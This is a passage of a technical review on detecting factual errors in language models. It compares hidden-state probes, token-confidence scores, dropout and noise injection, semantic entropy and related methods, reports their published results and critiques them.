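*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced an early probe for errors in language models, called SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers instead of a logistic regression, but the procedure was otherwise much the same.

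Most of their data were sentences that the model read rather than wrote. They built 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, companies and chemical elements. For five of the topics, they took facts from tables and made false sentences by substituting a value from another row. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They always tested the classifier on a topic missing from its training data, so that it could not succeed by learning which statements on that topic tend to be true.

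About half of the sentences were true, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%. SAPLMA reached 71% on average with OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama 2 7B, each at the best of five layers. Asking OPT directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave 54%. Another baseline reached 56% by comparing the probability of a statement after "It is true that" with its probability after "It is false that", which cancels out the effects of sentence length and rare words.

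The total probability of a sentence was even less suitable. OPT gave "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times that of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", mostly because the false sentence is shorter. SAPLMA gave the false sentence a 0.03 probability of being true and the true one 0.90. This example provides little evidence about confidence scores that correct for length.

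Azaria and Mitchell also tested SAPLMA on 245 sentences written by OPT, which three people checked against web searches. The AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.76, depending on the layer, but the accuracy was only 56% to 64%. The classifier rated about 70% of the sentences as true, although fewer than half were. Using some of the labelled sentences to choose a stricter threshold raised the accuracy at the best layer to 71%. The best layer was the 28th for OPT's own sentences, compared with the 20th for the table sentences. The probe's training on tidy statements thus carried over only partly to the model's own writing, which is a reason to train on the kind of answers one wants to check.

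### Finding the token that carries the answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on the models' own answers, which could be any length. They used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions. Their ten datasets covered trivia, arithmetic, film roles, the sentiment of film reviews and several kinds of reasoning. Most had 10,000 questions for training and 10,000 for testing.

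Earlier probes often read the last token of the reply. Orgad and colleagues instead looked for the exact answer tokens, which they define as those whose change would alter whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford", while the last token belongs to a remark that could change without making the answer wrong.

To find these tokens, the researchers first searched each reply for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, they usually asked Mistral 7B Instruct to copy out the short answer, trying up to five times, and dropped the question if that failed. A detector in use has no reference answer to search for, but in a trial on 1,000 trivia questions, each of the four models could extract the short answer from its own replies 95% to 99% of the time. One possible weakness is that the text search located the correct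 answers while a model located most of the wrong ones. If the two methods tend to stop at slightly different places, a probe could use that difference to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

Token confidence can use the exact answer tokens too. Suppose a model gives "Hartford" a probability of 0.9 and "iconic" a probability of 0.05. The minimum over the whole reply is 0.05, which makes the reply look doubtful because of an adjective. The minimum within the exact answer is 0.9. (A minimum suits an answer of several tokens, since one wrong token is enough to spoil a name or a number.)

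Orgad and colleagues computed these scores from probabilities and from logits, the raw scores before the softmax. The two can rank answers differently because a token's probability also depends on the logits of the other tokens. For example, a token with a logit of 2 has a probability of 0.665 if the other tokens have logits of 1 and 0, but 0.245 if they have logits of 3 and 1.

The table gives the AUROC of each score on TriviaQA.

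| Score | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B base | Llama 3 8B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit, whole reply | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Lowest logit, whole reply | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Lowest logit, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Lowest probability, exact answer | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
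| Probe, last token of reply | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Probe, last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

For Mistral 7B Instruct, the probe on the exact answer reached 0.85 and the mean logit only 0.60. Much of that gap comes from which tokens each method used. The lowest logit within the exact answer reached 0.75, which reduces the probe's advantage from 0.25 to 0.10. A probe on the last token reached 0.71, less than the lowest logit within the exact answer.

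On trivia, the probe's advantage was smaller still for the other three models, so it clearly won on only one of the four. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the probe scored 0.83 and the lowest logit 0.79. On the two base models, the probe did no better than the lowest probability within the exact answer, scoring 0.84 against 0.85 on Mistral and 0.82 against 0.82 on Llama.

The probe was much further ahead on some other tasks. In Winobias, a model must decide which of two people a pronoun refers to, as in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." Here "she" is the developer, but language models often follow the stereotype and choose the designer. On Mistral 7B Instruct, the probe reached 0.92, while no token-confidence score got above 0.59. On arithmetic problems, the probe also reached 0.92, against 0.75 for the lowest token probability in the answer.

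A probe may reach a high AUROC on Winobias without detecting the error in a particular answer. A model that follows stereotypes will fail on recognisable kinds of sentence, and a probe trained on labelled examples from the same dataset can learn what those sentences look like. Azaria and Mitchell avoided training on the test topic for a similar reason. The Winobias results suggest that the probe does learn this, because it reached 0.82 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Probing at the exact answer token added another 0.10.

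### Poor transfer to other tasks

If probes detected something common to all errors, a probe trained on trivia should also work on arithmetic. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the other nine. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but they overstate how well the probes transferred. When a probe ranked answers the wrong way round on a new dataset, Orgad and colleagues counted the reversed ranking, so an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7. Someone using the probe on unlabelled answers would not know that the ranking needed reversing.

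Even with this allowance, the transferred probes rarely beat the lowest logit within the exact answer, which requires no training. Transfer worked better between tasks that require similar skills, such as TriviaQA and questions about who played which film role. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several task-specific signals of truthfulness rather than a universal one.

Mrykhin and Malykh found even weaker transfer. Using Gemma 3 12B, they trained a linear probe on two of three datasets (trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions) and tested it on the third. The AUROC was 0.549 on trivia, 0.568 on mathematics and 0.512 on medicine, all close to chance. These datasets differ in answer format as well as subject. Azaria and Mitchell kept the format almost constant when they moved between topics, which may be why their classifier transferred much better.

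Some probe inputs transfer to new datasets better than others. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of input on seven datasets under matched conditions in *From Signals to Transfer*. Raw hidden states were among the best inputs when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, but they lost much of their lead on new datasets. Compressed inputs, such as the ten highest token probabilities, kept more of their performance. More complicated probes generally transferred worse, probably because they fitted peculiarities of the training data.

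### Right answers that the model rarely writes

A probe can also compare different answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one the probe scored as most likely to be correct. One question asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. Mistral 7B Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, once, and the probe's scores led to Blaenavon being selected.

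The researchers selected the trivia questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in at least half of its 30 attempts but gave the right one at least once. A majority vote was always wrong on these questions because of how they were selected. Picking one of the 30 answers at random was correct 15% of the time, and the probe's choice was correct 53% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that a model can encode the right answer in its activations and still usually write a wrong one.

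The 15% figure is a rather weak baseline. In the Welsh example, random choice among the 30 replies picks Blaenavon one time in 30, but random choice between the two different answers picks it half the time. A probe with no information about the towns could therefore beat 15% if its scores depended mainly on the answer given and not on how often the model gave it. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because many questions had more than two different answers, but random choice among distinct answers would have been a more informative baseline.

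Over all trivia questions, the probe brought a modest gain. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the probe's choices were right 71% of the time, against 67% for a majority vote and 63% for the model's ordinary answer. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the figures were 73%, 71% and 69%. For the base models, the probe did no better than a majority vote. In some cases it did worse. On questions that Mistral 7B Instruct mostly answered correctly but occasionally got wrong, a majority vote was correct 99% of the time and the probe only 89%.

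In a related test, Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict the pattern of the 30 answers from the hidden state of a single answer. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the probes were better at identifying questions that would produce more than ten different answers (AUROC 0.84) than those on which the model would keep repeating one wrong answer (0.67).

### A study in which token confidence did better

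Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) got the opposite ranking of the two signals in *Detection Without Correction*. They tested seven models ranging from 117 million to 7 billion parameters, with 500 TriviaQA questions as the main benchmark. Six were base models from the older GPT-2 and Pythia families, and the seventh was Qwen2.5-7B, trained to follow instructions.

Their probes read the hidden state at five positions. Position 0 comes after the question but before the first token of the answer, and positions 1 to 4 track the answer as the model writes it. The researchers used principal component analysis to reduce each hidden state to between 97 and 184 numbers, which give its coordinates along the directions in which the states vary most. They then fitted a logistic regression on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every fifth had served as the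 test set. For token confidence, they multiplied the token probabilities and normalised for length.

The table gives the share of questions that each model answered correctly, followed by the AUROC of each detector.

| Model | Correct answers | Best probe | Token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
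| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Token confidence had a higher AUROC than the probes in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, even though the table slightly favours the probes by using the best of five positions for each model. The abstract gives a gap of 0.157 for Pythia-6.9B, and the introduction gives 0.087 for Qwen2.5-7B, but the AUROCs in the results table differ by only 0.101 and 0.081. The smaller gaps are better to use because they follow from the reported scores.

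The AUROCs may not measure performance on TriviaQA alone. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy as 64.1%, but the model answered 61% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. Adding the 52 mostly easier questions from the study's two small side tasks gives 64.1%, and the AUROCs may include those questions too.

Roy and colleagues then used activation steering to try to correct errors with the direction the probe had found. They calculated the difference between the average hidden states of wrong and right answers, and added a multiple of it to the model's hidden state just before it began to answer. They tried three strengths in each direction on all seven models, and none of the 42 combinations corrected any wrong answers.

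The steering result is not evidence against probes as detectors, because a detector only needs a signal that accompanies errors, whether or not it causes them. A single direction for "wrong" also contains no information specific to Blaenavon, so moving a hidden state along it is unlikely to supply a missing fact. Choosing among answers that the model has already written, as Orgad and colleagues did, is a much easier task for a probe.

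Still, a rate of exactly zero is surprising. Roy and colleagues report zero even when they sampled the answers at random, yet Orgad and colleagues found that resampling alone often produces a right answer to a question the model first got wrong. The steering may have disrupted the replies, or the set-up may have been faulty. Roy and colleagues tested only additions at a single layer and position, so more elaborate steering could still work.

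### What could explain the disagreement

The most obvious difference between the two studies is the amount of training data. Orgad and colleagues had 10,000 labelled answers for TriviaQA, while Roy and colleagues trained each probe on at most a little over 400. But results from Srey and colleagues suggest that a few hundred labels provide most of the benefit, since the AUROC for Qwen3-8B rose only modestly beyond 128 to 256 examples. Mrykhin and Malykh trained a linear probe on 10,000 trivia answers from Qwen3-8B, using the second-last token, and it reached 0.762. This is better than the 0.671 for Qwen2.5-7B but well short of 0.85, so a large training set is not enough to reach the higher figure.

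Principal component analysis could also have removed useful information, because it keeps the directions with the most variation without considering the labels. If hidden states differ greatly by subject and only slightly by correctness, the slight difference may be lost. Roy and colleagues varied how much of the variation they kept, from 85% to 99%, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.01 to 0.02. These tests give no sign of a lost signal, but they did not report a probe on the full hidden state, so the last 1% could still contain one.

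There is better evidence that the choice of token matters. For Mistral 7B Instruct, moving the probe from the end of the question to the exact answer raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.85. A probe at a fixed position can miss the answer. If each word is one token, "Hartford" is the sixth token of "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", which is after the last position that Roy and colleagues probed.

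Their marking scheme limits how much this can explain, however. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and articles. A full sentence would fail that test, so the answers they marked correct must have been very short, and the first four tokens would usually have included at least part of the answer. But the fourth token may fall in the middle of a long name or after the end of a short one. A probe at a fixed position therefore has to learn from tokens with different roles, while a probe on the last exact answer token always reads the point where the answer ends.

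Strict marking may also have hurt the probes by training them on wrong labels, since a correct answer in different words would count as an error. Srey and colleagues compared ways of labelling the training answers and found that probes did best with labels from a language model that judged meaning, and worse with labels based on matching words.

The two studies also compared the probe with token-probability baselines of different strength. On TriviaQA, the average token probability over the whole reply had an AUROC of 0.60 for Mistral 7B Instruct but 0.76 for the base version. The second figure is about what Roy and colleagues found for their two largest models. On the base Mistral model, the average probability did slightly better than the probe at the end of the question (0.76 against 0.74), the same order as in the later study. On the base Llama model, the probe did better, with 0.73 against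 0.64 for the average probability.

No one has run both procedures on the same model with the same labels, so it is unknown how much each cause contributes. The two papers' results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. On trivia, a probe on the exact answer token is at least about as good as the best simple confidence score, and clearly better for some models. A probe that doesn't read that token can easily do worse than the confidence score. A simple linear probe may also miss some of the signal. Mrykhin and Malykh inserted a few trainable vectors into the model's input, which changed the hidden states that the probe read without changing the model's weights. The AUROC on trivia for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.762 to 0.856. Training took longer, about 85 minutes on one graphics processor, because each step had to run the whole language model.

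### Predicting an error before the answer

A probe can read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model writes its first token. A system could then search for documents, pass the question to a stronger model or decline to answer, without first producing a wrong reply. The probe adds very little computation, since it needs only one weighted sum over a state the model has already computed.

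On TriviaQA, probes at this point had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.77 for the four models Orgad and colleagues tested. Roy and colleagues obtained lower values, such as 0.630 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.663 for Pythia-1.4B. By adding the trainable vectors, Mrykhin and Malykh predicted errors before the answer more accurately than a plain linear probe did after it in eight of nine model-dataset combinations.

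Roy and colleagues argue that in larger models the signal is strongest before the answer begins, but their evidence is thin. Before any correction for running seven tests, AUROC fell significantly between position 0 and position 4 in two of the seven models. They state that the fall for Pythia-1.4B remains significant after correction. But its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large by chance alone, is 0.012, and the correction they name requires one below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, so neither fall is significant after correction. The best probe for Pythia-1.4B also reached an AUROC of 0.726, well above the 0.663 at position 0, so it used a later position or a different layer. In Orgad and colleagues' data, the signal was strong at the end of the question, weakened as the reply began, and peaked at the exact answer.

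A probe on the hidden state before the first token can only estimate how likely the model is to get a given question right. That state is the same whether the model goes on to write Caerleon or Blaenavon, so the probe cannot distinguish the wrong reply from the right one.

The confidence score that Roy and colleagues tested cannot give this early warning, because it averages over a finished reply. They present this as a limit of output-based methods in general, but the entropy of the first token's probabilities would be available just as early, since the model has computed them by the time it finishes processing the question. This entropy would probably be a weak signal for wordy models. When a reply begins "The capital of Connecticut is", the first distribution mostly reflects how to start the sentence, and the choice between Hartford and another city comes five tokens later.

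## Dropout and noise in large language models trained without dropout

Monte Carlo dropout did well on translation systems that were trained with dropout. Many large language models, including the Llama family, have no dropout layers. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) write in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* that recent models rely on dropout less than older ones, although some large ones still use it.

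Anyone with access to a network trained without dropout can still apply random masks to it, but training improved only the complete network, which may depend heavily on a few units. A masked version may therefore not fit the training data, so the Bayesian argument for dropout no longer applies.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, measured how dropout affects accuracy on CSQA, a set of 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They zeroed a random 1% of the outputs of the upper feed-forward blocks, which is about 41 of 4,096 numbers per block in Llama-2-7B-chat, their usual test model. Accuracy fell from 70.11% to 67.50%, or about 32 fewer correct answers. They tested only this rate and did not measure how well variation under dropout flagged wrong answers, so the result is not evidence that dropout fails as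 a detector.

Models can withstand much more dropout in easier conditions. Fornasiere and colleagues applied it to the activations of one short sentence in a prompt, using eight models whose technical reports mention no dropout in training. All eight still answered simple questions about the text with at least 95% accuracy at a dropout rate of 0.46, and one did so at 0.86. Unlike in the CSQA test, most of the prompt was untouched and the answer was a single token. When a model writes out its reasoning under dropout, one error can make all the later steps wrong.

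The eight models could also identify which of two sentences the researchers had applied dropout to, with at least 80% accuracy once the dropout rate was high enough. This suggests that dropout puts the models in an unusual state that they can detect. However, they could also identify the sentence when the researchers added random noise instead, so noise is unusual for them too.

### Adding noise instead of removing units

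Liu and colleagues' own detector leaves every unit on and adds a little noise. They start with the same average over sets of weights as Gal and Ghahramani, and replace the unknown posterior with a simple distribution around the trained model. All the weights keep their trained values except the biases in some of the feed-forward blocks, which are constants that the network adds to each unit. They draw each of these biases at random between its trained value and that value plus α, which sets the strength of the noise. In practice, they add the noise to the activations, which has about the same effect and lets the model write several answers in parallel, each with its own noise.

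In their main example, Llama-2-7B-chat answers questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each answer, they draw a vector of random numbers between 0 and 0.07 and add it to the feed-forward activations in layers 20 to 32, the top part of the network. They use the same vector in each of these layers and at every token. The model then writes its reasoning and a final answer. They repeat this with new noise until they have ten answers.

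The model also picks its tokens at random, at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a value below 1 concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits, which in the earlier example raises the probability of Canberra from 0.665 to 0.867 and lowers that of Sydney from 0.245 to 0.117 and that of Melbourne from 0.090 to 0.016.

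The noise is the same across layers because each layer adds its update to a running total, where independent noise would partly cancel. If twelve layers each added independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sum would have a standard deviation of √12, or about 3.5, compared with 12 if they all added the same noise. On GSM8K with Llama 3.2 3B, the AUROC was 0.765 without noise, 0.802 with independent noise and 0.827 with shared noise.

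The score is the answer entropy, the entropy of the final answers without the reasoning that led to them:

H = −Σⱼ p(aⱼ) log p(aⱼ),

where p(aⱼ) is the share of the sampled answers that equal aⱼ. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a question about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. Two of three sampled replies end in 3, which is correct, and one ends in 4. The shares are 2/3 and 1/3, so with natural logarithms

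H = 0.667 × 0.405 + 0.333 × 1.099 = 0.637.

Liu and colleagues give an entropy of 0.275, which is the value with base-10 logarithms and shares rounded to 0.67 and 0.33. In bits it would be 0.918. Changing the base multiplies every entropy by the same constant, so it does not affect the AUROC, but anyone who copies a threshold from one implementation to another needs to check which base each uses.

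The entropy is 0 when all ten answers are identical, 0.325 when nine agree and one differs, and 2.303, the maximum, when all ten are different. A question counts as a hallucination if the most common of the ten answers is wrong, so the detector does not assess individual replies.

### How much the noise helps

On GSM8K, noise raised the AUROC for Llama-2-7B-chat from 0.716 to 0.761 (71.56 and 76.14 on the percentage scale Liu and colleagues use). Accuracy did not fall; it was 23.64% without noise and 24.09% with it. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other models and two other datasets. Each table cell gives the AUROC without noise, then with it.

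| Model | GSM8K (mathematics) | CSQA (everyday knowledge) | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
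| Llama 2 13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

The average gain was 0.046 on mathematics, 0.020 on everyday knowledge and 0.011 on trivia. Liu and colleagues suggest that the effect of the noise builds up over a chain of reasoning, whereas a trivia answer is only a few tokens long.

Raising the temperature is a simpler way than adding noise to make the answers more varied, but it was not enough to match the noise. Without noise, the AUROC on GSM8K stopped improving between temperatures of 0.8 and 1.0, while adding noise at 0.8 raised it further. Shuffling the worked examples in the prompt before each answer is another simple way to add variety. For Llama 3.2 3B, shuffling helped nearly as much as noise on TriviaQA (0.783 against 0.785) but not at all on GSM8K (0.761 against 0.765 for the plain method).

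On TriviaQA, the choice of score mattered more than adding noise. For Llama-2-7B-chat, predictive entropy, which uses the token probabilities of the ten answers and corrects for length, reached 0.793 without noise and 0.799 with it. Answer entropy reached 0.751 with noise.

Liu and colleagues interpret the variation caused by noise as epistemic uncertainty, but their results support this interpretation less strongly than they support the method's usefulness. The training data influence how the masked versions of a network trained with dropout behave, whereas the noise strength α has no such link to the training data. For each model and dataset, the researchers chose α from six values by checking which worked best on validation questions, and their choices ranged from 0.01 to 0.11. The method therefore needs some labelled answers, but no training. When they used one relative noise level for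 all three datasets with Llama 3.2 3B, the gain on GSM8K fell from 0.062 to 0.034.

The form of the noise made little difference. On CSQA, noise centred on zero worked nearly as well as positive noise, and so did Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the uniform noise. Adding noise to the lower, middle or upper layers also helped, though the gain was smallest in the upper layers, which the main experiments used. (The layer comparison is labelled Llama-2-7B-chat, but its scores without noise and with upper-layer noise match those of the 13B model in the main results, so one of the labels may be wrong.) These results suggest that wrong answers are generally less stable than correct ones, whatever disturbs the model.

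### Resampling words from a fixed model

Semantic entropy is the best-known way to detect errors from the spread of several answers, and it leaves the network unchanged. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes it as the entropy of the text a model generates, measured over meanings so that different wordings of the same answer do not count as disagreement.

Suppose a model gives ten answers about the capital of Australia: "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times, "The capital is Canberra" once and "Sydney" twice. Counted as four different texts, the answers have an entropy of 1.28. Grouped by meaning, into eight for Canberra and two for Sydney, they have an entropy of 0.50. If every answer is a bare number, semantic entropy is the same as answer entropy because there are no differences in wording to group.

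With semantic entropy, the answers differ only because the model picks its tokens at random from the same probabilities each time. Dropout or noise changes the network itself between runs, so the probabilities change too, and even a model that always picks its most probable token can give different answers. Liu and colleagues tested noise this way, at a temperature of zero, and the answers still varied more on questions that the model got wrong.

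They describe the spread from random word choice as mainly aleatoric and the spread from noise as epistemic, but the spread from word choice can also reflect missing knowledge. A model that has never learned Australia's capital may split its probability between Canberra and Sydney, so its sampled answers will vary even though the question has only one right answer. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* accordingly treats high entropy as a possible sign of missing knowledge. The two kinds of spread also overlapped on the GSM8K questions, where answer entropy from noise alone and from temperature alone had a correlation of 0.58. Each may still carry information the other lacks, and noise did raise the AUROC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA from 0.757 to 0.772.

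The drawback of semantic entropy is that it requires generating many answers to check one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* uses a Bayesian estimator that reached the same detection performance with 41% fewer answers on average.

### Estimating the spread from one pass

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains linear probes to predict semantic entropy from a hidden state, which avoids repeated sampling when the probe is used. For training, the model generates several answers to each question, and their semantic entropy replaces the right-or-wrong label used in ordinary probe training, so no reference answers are needed. The trained probe uses the hidden state of a single answer to estimate how much the answers would vary if the model generated more of them.

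On Llama 2 7B, these probes detected hallucinations better than probes trained on right-or-wrong labels, and they also transferred better to new tasks. This is possibly because disagreement among answers means much the same thing in trivia as in medicine, while the features that mark a wrong answer may depend on the subject. The probes still did worse than sampling methods that used about ten times as much computation. Because they are trained to predict entropy, they can also miss a wrong answer that the model would repeat every time, since the correct prediction in that case is low entropy.

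*FLUE* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2025) instead draws random samples inside a single pass. The method relies on the fact that neighbouring layers in the middle and upper parts of a language model often have very similar hidden states. It selects a run of these layers in which every pair has a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.) At each token, it mixes the vectors from these layers using random positive weights that add up to 1. Each mix gives a slightly different prediction for the next token, and drawing many mixes takes little computation because the model has already computed the layers.

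Suppose three layers have the values 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9 at one position in their vectors. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a weighted average of 1.04, and weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 0.97. If the values were 1, 3 and −1 instead, the same weights would give 1.2 and 0. The samples therefore spread out more when the layers' values differ more. A small learned network then combines the tokens' uncertainties into a single score for the reply.

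Gao and colleagues present FLUE as an approximation to Monte Carlo dropout and offer a proof that the two output distributions become the same in a limit. In that limit, the selected layers all point in the same direction and the random weights all become equal, so the mixes stop varying. The proof therefore gives little reason to expect the spread measured in practice to resemble the spread under dropout. Support for FLUE has to come from its experimental results, which cover eight models.

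| Dataset | Semantic entropy, average of 8 models | FLUE, average of 8 models | Semantic entropy, Llama 3.1 8B | FLUE, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.767 | 0.808 | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.751 | 0.775 | 0.748 | 0.618 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.754 | 0.800 | 0.756 | 0.579 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.869 | 0.770 | 0.876 | 0.742 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.867 | 0.807 | 0.886 | 0.578 |

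FLUE had the higher average AUROC on three of the five datasets, but semantic entropy scored much higher on the other two, arithmetic and biomedicine. On Llama 3.1 8B, the newest model in the comparison, FLUE was much worse on all five. FLUE was faster, taking 15 minutes on a sample of SQuAD questions with Llama 2 7B, compared with 76 minutes for semantic entropy with ten answers. Some of FLUE's accuracy may come from the learned network that combines the token scores, since semantic entropy has no comparable step.

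### Small classifiers with dropout switched on

The largest survey of how Transformers behave under Monte Carlo dropout, *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (Caiado and Hahsler, 2026), tested 19 much smaller models, with between about 4 million and 355 million parameters, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Caiado and Hahsler fine-tuned each model to label a statement true or false, so none generated text in these tests. Half of the items tested what they call memory, by asking whether an answer to a question about a Wikipedia passage was correct. The other half tested what they call reasoning, by asking whether a sentence was a sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

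They ran every test item 100 times with a dropout rate of 0.1. Ten of the 19 models were less accurate than with dropout off. The worst case was a version of RoBERTa already specialised for reading comprehension, whose accuracy fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, the level of a coin toss. Most of the losses were much smaller. The fifth largest was 4.4 points, or about nine items if the test set had 200 items, as the method section specifies. (The abstract gives 1,000, which is the size of the whole dataset including the training items.)

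The researchers also scored each pass separately and averaged the 100 accuracies. Monte Carlo dropout normally averages the predictions first and scores the result, which can be more accurate. Suppose three passes assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to the correct label. The third pass is wrong, but the average probability is 0.7, which gives the right label. The reported drops in accuracy therefore apply to a typical single pass and may overstate the harm to the averaged prediction. The study also did not test whether items with unstable predictions were more often wrong, as they must be for instability to help detect errors.

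Caiado and Hahsler conclude that dropout harms memory far more than reasoning, but the small drop they found in reasoning accuracy is not evidence that reasoning withstands dropout. When they raised the dropout rate to 0.6 throughout the network, average accuracy fell from 80.4% to 53.3% on memory and from 50.8% to 49.7% on reasoning. Guessing gives 50% on these items, so the average model could hardly do the reasoning task even with dropout off, and its accuracy had almost no room to fall.

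Averaging over passes does seem to improve such classifiers' calibration. Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026) found in *UAT-LITE* that Monte Carlo dropout gave BERT-type models better-calibrated probabilities than a single pass. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out examples, did better still on data like the training data and needs only one pass.

### Dropout in adapters

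Some large language models do meet dropout after their main training. Developers often fine-tune them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each of the chosen matrices. If W₀ is a frozen weight matrix and h is its input, the output becomes

(W₀ + BA)h,

where B and A are two thin matrices known together as an adapter. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 8, fine-tuning adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Developers can apply dropout to the adapter during fine-tuning and keep it on afterwards. The masks then act only on a part of the model that trained with them.

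In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) tried this with Llama 2 7B on six sets of multiple-choice or true-false questions, using a dropout rate of 0.1 and ten passes. Accuracy hardly changed, and the average calibration error fell only from 0.198 to 0.188. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result with Llama 3.1 8B on the same tasks, where dropout reduced the average calibration error from 0.121 to 0.112.

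Other methods improved calibration far more than dropout. Yang and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution around the trained adapter weights, which reduced the calibration error on one set of questions from 0.312 to 0.021, while dropout only reduced it to 0.294. In a separate comparison with held-out labels, temperature scaling reduced the error on another set from 0.261 to 0.046, while dropout reduced it to 0.256. Dropout may have helped less partly because adapter dropout leaves the billions of frozen weights unchanged, so predictions vary little between passes.

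Zhang and colleagues' own method also uses random masks. A rank-8 adapter is a sum of eight simple components, but instead of fixing how often each one is turned off, the method learns a separate probability for each. The average calibration error fell to 0.041. Turning off a fixed number of randomly chosen components did worse, even at the best number, which varied from task to task. Much of the benefit therefore comes from fitting the masks to the data, as Gal, Hron and Kendall had argued about dropout rates in general.

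Most of these adapter results concern calibration on questions with a fixed list of answers. They do not show whether dropout assigns higher uncertainty to wrong answers than to right ones, especially in free text. Zhang and colleagues ran one test with free-text answers, on TriviaQA, using agreement between answers generated under different masks as the confidence score. Their learned masks reached an AUROC of 0.821, about the same as the 0.819 of an earlier method that puts Gaussian distributions on adapter weights. The test did not include ordinary dropout.

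### Dropout in a separate checking model

Developers can also apply dropout to a second model that checks the generator's output. They can choose a checker that has dropout layers even if the generator has none, and the method works when the generator returns only text. However, it measures the checker's uncertainty about its own assessment, not the generator's uncertainty about its answer.

In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) built such a checker from DeBERTa, a Transformer that classifies text. The checker takes a source passage, a question and a response, and estimates the probability that the response is a hallucination. They trained and tested it on HaluEval, a dataset of 30,000 responses that includes false ones ChatGPT wrote on request. A single pass classified 91.3% of the 4,500 test responses correctly. Averaging 20 passes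 with dropout on raised this to 93.2%, or about 85 more responses.

Dropout barely changed how well the checker ranked the responses, with AUROC rising from 0.977 to 0.978. The gain in accuracy came from responses near the decision threshold, where averaging moved some scores to the correct side. A better threshold for the single pass might have achieved part of that gain, but Chundru and Biswas did not test this. They also did not report how well the spread between passes, on its own, identified the checker's mistakes.

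These scores are high partly because some of the false responses are easy to recognise. When the researchers removed the source passage, the F1 score (a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms) on the question-answering part fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, so the checker could identify most false answers there without a source. On claims from biomedical papers, which were not in its training data, the checker reached an AUROC of only 0.515 in a single pass and labelled nearly all the claims as hallucinations.

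## Flagging errors inside long answers

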